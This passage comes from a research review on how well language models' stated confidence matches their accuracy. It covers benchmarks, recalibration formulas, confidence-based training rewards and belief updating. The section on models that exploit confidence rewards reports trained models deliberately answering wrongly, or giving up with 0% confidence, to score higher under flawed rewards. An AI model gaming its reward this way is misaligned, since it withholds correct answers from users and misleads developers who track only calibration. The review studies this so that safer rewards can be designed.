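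Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the arithmetic questions. On the unknowable questions, they tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more than a quarter of the time. This would have been very unlikely if all four options had been equally plausible, so the questions probably contained clues. Flash-Lite's overconfidence came mostly from the spatial and word-lookup questions.

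Word lookup also produced most of the refusals, mainly because models would not reproduce copyrighted text. Counting these refusals as guesses at 25% makes the confidence measure depend partly on copyright policy.

ConfidenceBench compares the effects of reasoning better than LifeEval does, because it tested the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Some extra reasoning seems to help, but the difference between the standard and high settings is well within the variation between runs.

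### Round numbers and reworded prompts

The confidence a model states also depends on the scale that the prompt offers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

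The researchers then changed the scale on which the models reported confidence. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best on a scale of 0 to 20 and worst on a scale of 0 to 5. Switching from 0 to 100 to the 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2's score on their measure only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means that confidence uses all the available information. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still chose numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. This suggests that the confidence they report depends partly on habit.

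*Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence was less stable when researchers reworded the request for confidence (average robustness score 0.913) than when they reworded the request for an answer (0.986). Xu and colleagues found that telling the 2024 models to answer as an "expert" or a "layman" changed their confidence but left their accuracy about the same.

Calibration also depends on when a model is asked for its confidence. Before GPT-4o answered a set of ten questions, Xu and colleagues asked it how many it could answer correctly. On expert-level chemistry, this reduced the expected calibration error to 0.16, from 0.49 when the model gave a confidence with each answer. However, because the estimate covers all ten questions together, it can't show which answers to check.

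### Whether stated confidence reflects internal uncertainty

A model's stated confidence may be wrong because the model has no good internal estimate, or because the number it states doesn't reflect the estimate it has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) favours the second explanation for open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. These models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, but the spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers better than their stated confidence does.

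*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the source of models' stated confidence by blocking and swapping activity inside them. A model forms its confidence while answering, stores it just after the answer, and uses it to produce a number when asked. The stored information explains variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't, and the paper interprets it as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality.

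Kumaran's experiment casts doubt on that interpretation. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, then in a separate step chose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by a median of 0.20 in AUROC across four non-reasoning models. For token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02.

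The same result could arise if a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, even if that confidence was a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. The remainder thus seems to reflect whether the model will stand by its answer. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence behind an answer, but four reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

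Reading a model's internal state directly may not help much in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), predictions from internal activity had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probabilities.

A model's wording can also misrepresent its internal uncertainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score was 1 minus the difference between this rating and the model's internal confidence. They measured internal confidence in three ways, using token probabilities, hidden states, and agreement among ten resampled continuations of each step.

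Over whole traces, decisiveness had a 0.63 correlation with the token measure but only a 0.10 correlation with agreement among samples. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would say the same thing again. By that standard, these models' wording conveys very little. The scores depend on how the researchers converted token probabilities to a scale from 0 to 1, so the correlations are easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

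Wording that is faithful to a model's internal confidence can still be badly overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 6% of the time. The decisiveness of its wording was 0.68, which matched its internal confidence fairly well, at between 0.65 and 0.73 depending on the measure. Prompts that had made the wording of non-reasoning models more faithful had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

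### Asking about effort and ability

Other self-ratings may predict a model's success better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks in eight domains and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on effort, ability, understanding, confidence and three emotional qualities. The study treated high effort as a sign of likely failure. On the standard tasks, the best rating had an AUROC that was on average 0.10 higher than that of confidence for proprietary models and 0.08 higher for open ones.

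Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement. But effort and ability repeatedly performed best, and effort also had the lowest calibration error after the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on tasks that relied mainly on recall. This makes sense, because recalling a wrong fact can take a model as little effort as recalling a right one. More elaborate ways of asking for confidence eliminated the gap for GPT-5.2 mini, but not for the two open models in that comparison.

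The ratings were less useful when models had to act on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 32% of the hard questions it attempted when it was free to abstain, and 39% when it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash rarely abstained, and its accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 53.0%.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers have measured the calibration of some newer models.

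*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. On 123 questions in the easier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always gave at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 answers, and 95% of those were right. It gave 80% to 89% confidence to another 20, of which 13 were right. Fable 5's lower confidence ratings would help a user decide which answers to check, although 20 answers are too few to measure its calibration in that range.

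Open mathematical problems are a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. After the researchers excluded conjectures that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine.

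The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% probability. Its ranking of the conjectures was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or higher, but only five of the other 70. Several of these nine solutions shared an argument, so the evidence for the ranking comes from fewer than nine independent successes.

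The gap is still a calibration error even though the model chose the conjectures itself, since calibrated forecasts above 50% should come true at the stated rate. But the study can't show how the model rates problems it would give a low chance of solving, because it includes only conjectures the model chose.

### Medicine, law and differences between subjects

A model's calibration can differ between subjects largely because some subjects are harder. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.03 in high-school biology, where it was right 95% of the time, and 0.21 in high-school physics, where it was right 72% of the time. A low calibration error on an easy medical exam is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on specialist cases.

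*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that a language model's confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level medical questions. Five correction methods failed to fix this. Accuracy was 26% when the model searched for documents on every question, substantially higher than when its confidence determined whether to search.

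Specialised training doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was more overconfident than a general-purpose model on both tasks. Exam questions tend to supply all the necessary facts and a correct option, but real cases may not. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes tests that omit clinical information or the correct option to check whether a model's confidence falls when it should.

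In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a marked pattern of high-confidence errors, defined as wrong conclusions given with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. According to the paper, the rate of these errors is not a formal measure of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated system that gave every case 90% confidence would make high-confidence errors in 10% of cases.

Gani and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 82% of questions correctly in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, but 11% in the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Its decisiveness fell only from 0.62 to 0.55, so its tone would give a lawyer little sign of the drop in accuracy.

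Most of these benchmarks use questions with one correct answer. Lawyers and physicians often need a longer reply, such as a contract review, which can contain both sound and unsound advice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for such replies. Grouping replies by meaning partly addresses this, but a single confidence score for a whole contract review still wouldn't show which clause to check.

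## Experiments that train or adjust models to be calibrated

Developers can correct an overconfident model's confidence scores without changing the model, or they can train the model to produce better scores. Correcting the scores takes much less compute, and it is enough for some faults.

### Correcting confidence after training

To recalibrate a model, developers collect answers that they can check and fit a formula to them. The simplest formula is temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, the temperature T:

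new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds become the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1, so the confidence falls to about 0.81. Temperatures above 1 move every confidence towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move it away. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the best log score on the collected answers.

Temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 50%. If a model gives 80% to every answer and is right 40% of the time, even an enormous temperature only brings the 80% down to 50%. Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

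ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + b

Setting a to 1 and b to −1.79 divides all the odds by six, which turns 80% into 40%.

Isotonic regression adjusts confidence using a step function that never decreases, instead of a smooth curve. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and gets 50, 65, 55 and 85 of them right. The success rate drops between the 70% and 80% groups, so the method pools them and assigns both 60%. It changes the 60% group to 50% and the 90% group to 85%. A step function can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the confidences, but it can also fit chance variation. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, suggests isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 answers to fit.

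None of these methods can move a less confident answer above a more confident one, as long as a is positive in Platt scaling. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and a was positive every time. A user who checks the least confident tenth of answers would therefore check the same answers before and after the correction. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between the 70% and 80% groups, so it may change the AUROC a little.

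This guarantee applies only when the model gives a single confidence per answer. When a model gives a probability to each of several options, temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. The model's preferred option stays the same, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change. For example, a model might split one question 60–40 between two options, and on another give 62% to one option and divide the rest equally among three others. At a temperature of 2, the 60% becomes 55% and the 62% becomes 42%.

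*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared such methods on image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.050. A more flexible method, with 10,100 adjustable numbers fitted to 5,000 images, raised the ECE to 0.255. The network's overconfidence followed a simple pattern, so temperature scaling could correct most of it by adjusting one number.

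Guo and colleagues also suggest that such networks become overconfident because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its log score on them by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on those images got worse.

Recalibrating a model on a small set of test answers can be harmful. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that if the set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero. That temperature turns every confidence above 50% on a yes-or-no question into 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time will answer 20 independent questions without an error about one time in eight. One remedy they describe is forbidding corrections that raise confidence.

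In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use a related safeguard in a small model that routes court letters to the right office. They limit the range of temperatures and report when the data could not determine one. They also fit a temperature to a small set of labelled development examples, but pull it towards the value from a synthetic set when that estimate is uncertain.

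### Whether a correction carries over to new material

A correction learned in one field can make confidence worse in another. Suppose a program gives 80% confidence to every answer, but is right 60% of the time in law and always right in arithmetic. A temperature fitted to the law questions lowers its confidence to 60%. Applying the same temperature to arithmetic doubles the error there from 20 percentage points to 40. Developers need labelled answers from the field where people will use the program.

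*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on clean images can worsen calibration on degraded ones. The fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises a confidence of 90% to almost 99%. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images and also reduced it on most degraded images. In severe low light, where the model was already very overconfident, the same temperature raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

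Other results are mixed. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence that the small language model Mistral-7B showed on material outside its training domain. But *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to each of three datasets, and each correction improved calibration on the other two. Some of these corrections worked better on a new dataset than one fitted to that dataset, where the miscalibration was too weak to learn from. A correction probably carries over when the model errs in the same direction and by a similar amount on both datasets, which developers can't know without checking some answers from the new one.

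A modest number of labelled examples may be enough to adjust a classifier to a new kind of text. *Baszta* (2026) tested a classifier of harmful Polish text using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, both fitted to the original kind of text, left F1 at about 0.22 on a new kind. In a separate test with a later version of the classifier, temperatures and cut-offs fitted to 172 examples of the new text raised F1 from 0.603 to 0.699 on the other 348. *Baszta* describes this as temperature scaling "transferring", but the temperatures were fitted to the new text, so the result mainly supports collecting examples of the new text. It also doesn't show that calibration improved, because F1 measures only the classifier's decisions.

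### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Recalibration can't add information that a model's confidence lacks. To add it, developers have to change the model. Many already use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For reasoning models, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

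Under this reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so the model should always guess. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize a model for claiming 100% confidence in every guess.

Even the model's internal probabilities stop matching how often its answers are right. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it picks A 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always picks A, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, so the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers both approach 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

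Antunes and colleagues analyze a reward equal to a choice's outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the probability the model gave that choice. A choice given 60% earns 0.4 if right and −0.6 if wrong. They show that the average training step under this reward is exactly half the step from training directly on the Brier score. When developers know the right answer for every training example, they can therefore train on the Brier score itself and avoid the random variation that comes from sampling choices. Reinforcement learning is more useful when developers can see only the outcome of the choice the model made.

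### A reward that includes confidence

A language model that reasons before answering has far too many possible responses to score them all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model write its answer followed by a confidence q, and use the reward

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

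p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports the true probability. That reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. Because the reward rises with the chance of being right, the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose correctness it can judge with more certainty.

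The squared error can't do this alone because, as noted earlier, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score.

Replacing the squared error with the log score also fails, even though both are proper scoring rules. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. A coin-flip answer given with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.693 on average, or about −0.19, so the model scores higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An honest attempt scores higher than a deliberate error only when its chance of being correct is above about 65%.

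Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough compared with it. The proof doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded.

### What the reward achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Answering each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They mixed these with irrelevant paragraphs and removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

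| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
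| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training produced a model whose stated confidence was useless. It had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores that a model with that accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, adding confidence to the reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error.

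The improvement was smaller on the other tasks, where the ECE was 0.21. That is less than half the error of ordinary training, but seven times the error on HotpotQA and only slightly lower than the 0.24 from a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers. The difference in AUROC was clearer, at 0.68 against the second model's 0.58. HotpotQA may have given the model a cue that the other tasks lacked, since a missing paragraph, unlike a forgotten fact, is a visible reason for low confidence.

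The results in mathematics were also weaker. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the model had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training. The second trained model had an equally good ECE and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but using it requires running two large models, whereas the first model gives its own confidence.

The reward came with a prompt that told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, so Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. On HotpotQA, adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the model trained with the new reward raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

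The model's confidences also remained inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should not add up to more than 100%. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other tasks.

### Models that exploit confidence rewards

Damani and colleagues found no clear cases of a model answering wrongly on purpose, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found some in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained three models, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, under rewards that a model should be able to exploit, according to the mathematics, and rewards that it shouldn't.

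One exploitable reward is correctness minus twice the squared error. With honest confidence, its expected value is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative when the chance of success is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher on hard questions. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on another adapted version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
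|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses in accuracy closely match the predictions. The log-score reward favours deliberate errors on more questions than the reward that doubles the squared error, and it lowered accuracy more. Both rewards reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on hard questions than on easy ones: it fell from about 40–50% to nearly zero on a set of difficult maths problems, but changed little on easy problems from another maths set, where the model was right 95% of the time.

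In some of these cases the model replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That is honest, and it may be the best reply when both relevant paragraphs are missing. But the model also gave up on questions it could often have answered, and a developer who looked only at calibration would not have noticed the problem.

Tan and colleagues work out general conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, reporting the true probability must give the highest expected reward, and that expected reward must rise with the chance of being right. The log score can meet these conditions over nearly the whole range if developers give it a small enough weight, about 0.19 in the paper's test. With that weight, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

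Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to state lower confidence. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training, because a reward determines which behaviour would score best but training may not produce it. With the safe reward that penalised overconfidence most, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult maths set, compared with 53% with ordinary training.

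### Confidence values that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three open models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, although many of the answers were wrong. They prove that training changes a model's tendency to state a given confidence in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model outputs a confidence of 30% once in a thousand answers, training will hardly make that output more common, even where 30% is correct.

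Training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with the reward from Damani and colleagues lowered its expected calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on maths and from 0.47 to 0.31 on other tasks. The improvement came mostly from the model shifting its confidence between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 60%, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%. The average target is still 60%. The model learns to state confidence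 from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

Adding this step lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both. The step also lowered the ECE under all four other confidence rewards the researchers tried, so the benefit probably does not depend on one formula. An error of 18 points on unfamiliar tasks is still too large for a user who sets a specific confidence cut-off.

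### A preregistered failure

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how badly a lack of low-confidence examples can affect fine-tuning. The aim was to get from one reply the information about a model's confidence that normally takes ten replies. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the confidence it was meant to learn to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

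The preregistered plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed almost every example of low confidence. The model learned to state about 95% confidence regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, so the study failed under the plan's rules.

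A second attempt, which was not preregistered, used all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The successful model was no longer stuck at high confidence, but it almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77% of those it gave 95%. Recalibration could easily correct those two numbers, because the two groups of answers differ so much in accuracy, but it could not restore the model's overall accuracy, which fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

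The paper calls its target "self-consistency", but the target counts correct replies rather than matching ones, so computing it requires an answer key. The AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-reply signal is therefore much higher than a user could expect from checking whether ten replies agree. The second attempt is best understood as training on the model's known success rate, and it needs a preregistered replication.

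### Training to a target set by the user

A user may not want a number at all. The hospital that answers automatically only above 75% confidence could put that target in its request and let the model decide whether to answer. With a target t, a suitable reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of success is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

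This is positive only when p is above t. For the hospital, a wrong answer costs 3.

An earlier team trained a model on this reward with many different targets, but its behaviour hardly changed from one target to another. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%, but after the division wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score +1 at both targets, so the model can't learn that errors matter more at the higher one.

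He and colleagues removed the division. The large penalties at high targets then made training unstable, so they gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets during training. Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering is the better choice.

With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the highest target.

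The researchers compared this method with the reward from Damani and colleagues, using a simple rule that withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. They also scored usefulness, counting both errors and needless abstentions. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on explicit targets missed them by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 9.0 for the other method, but was less useful overall. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on explicit targets did better on both measures when the researchers pooled all the questions.

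Training on explicit targets also gives finer control. The 30-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so a cut-off of 75% had the same effect as one of 80%. The model trained on explicit targets responded to changes of one percentage point in the target on competition maths problems. However, the user can't tell whether an answer given at a target of 75% has a 76% or a 99% chance of being right.

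Neither method worked well on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard questions about obscure facts. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on explicit targets missed those targets by an average of 37 points, about the same as with the other method. A user who asked for 90% accuracy on these questions would have received mostly wrong answers.

### From small models to frontier models

All these training experiments on language models used open models with about 2 to 30 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are probably much larger, and their developers train them on many more kinds of task. The mathematics of the rewards applies at any size, but experiments are needed to determine how far training moves a model towards the highest-reward behaviour and whether that behaviour carries over to new tasks.

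Increasing model size might improve calibration. In the study by He and colleagues, models trained on either reward missed their targets by less at 30 billion parameters than at 4 billion. But the larger models were also more accurate, which makes any target easier to meet, and two sizes are too few to show a trend. A more capable model might also learn sooner that deliberate errors increase a faulty reward. Tan and colleagues used too narrow a range of model sizes to test this.

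The shortage of low confidences may well affect frontier models too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never stated a confidence below 90% in one of the benchmark tests described earlier. If developers trained such a model with a confidence reward, the reward would have few low confidences to reinforce. Fine-tuning the model beforehand might fix this, but nobody has published a test of this on a frontier model.

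The rewards also depend on an automatic check of each answer. If the check wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten, a model that is always right will get the most reward by stating 90% confidence, so training calibrates it to the checker instead of to the truth. Such errors are uncommon in arithmetic and short factual questions, but people increasingly use frontier models for long reports, legal analysis and research, where the checker may itself be a miscalibrated language model.

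## Experiments on how models change their confidence

Most of the training experiments above scored a model's confidence once per answer. In use, a model may have to give its confidence again after it receives new evidence, after it reasons further, or after a user objects without offering evidence. An ideal reasoner would respond differently in each case.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

When new evidence arrives, confidence should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives. In the earlier example of a program that checks an archive, confidence starts at 80%, and a confirmation raises it to 92% while a contradiction lowers it to 36%.

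A real system that keeps reasoning about a question gets no new outside information, but it can still find a mistake or a better argument. Its confidence should therefore tend to rise when its answer is right and fall when it is wrong. A reasoner with unlimited time would have nothing to revise, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew.

Pressure alone should not change a model's confidence. If a user would ask "Are you certain about that?" regardless of the answer, the question gives the model no reason to doubt it.

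In all three cases, an ideal reasoner's average confidence afterwards should equal its confidence now. The archive confirms 78 of every 100 answers and contradicts 22, so the average after the check is

0.78 × 92.3% + 0.22 × 36.4% = 80%

If a program expects its confidence to average 85% after a check, it should already be reporting 85%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale when its expected future value equals its current value. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives this property for a patient's estimated risk. A test result can change an ideal estimate a lot, but on average the estimate does not then keep moving in the same direction.

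### Advice from another model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. The models then answered again after receiving advice from a second language model whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it or gave no answer. Half the prompts showed the model its first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

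The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities after temperature scaling, and compared it with the ideal confidence given by Bayes' rule. The table shows how many percentage points the final confidence in the first answer was above or below that ideal for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreeing | +5 | +9 |
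| Opposing | −30 | +9 |

When the model received no advice, showing it its own answer made it overconfident by 21 points, and it never changed that answer. Across all conditions, it changed its answer 13% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because in a separate test with very easy questions, the model corrected a wrong answer displayed as its own about three times in four.

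Opposing advice caused the reverse error. When the first answer was hidden, such advice moved confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of about 63%. A fall 2.6 times as large would take its confidence to about 36%, and the model would switch to the other answer.

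An ideal reasoner switches answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched half the time at 92% confidence when the adviser was 60% accurate, and at 77% confidence when the adviser was 50% accurate. Some of these switches would have happened without advice, because the model samples its replies at random, but sampling can't explain how much this confidence level rose with the adviser's accuracy.

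GPT-4o made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence without access to its token probabilities. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer stays visible, so the two errors partly cancel. The 9-point gap for answers that were visible and opposed therefore makes the model's updating look better than it was.

### Learning from a series of choices

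Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can accumulate evidence over five rounds. In each round a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which flight the user preferred. The users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible sets of preferences.

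The ideal program starts by treating all 624 sets as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely better than guessing among three flights. People improved from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

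The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on example conversations. Gemma reached 61% after five rounds when the assistant in the examples always chose correctly, and 76% when the assistant was the ideal program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. This is probably because the ideal program bases each guess on the choices so far, while an assistant that is always correct makes first-round choices that no evidence could justify.

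The training also carried over to new tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on a hotel task and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. When 500 human participants acted as the users, only the fine-tuned models improved from round to round. However, the original models started well because people's preferences are fairly predictable.

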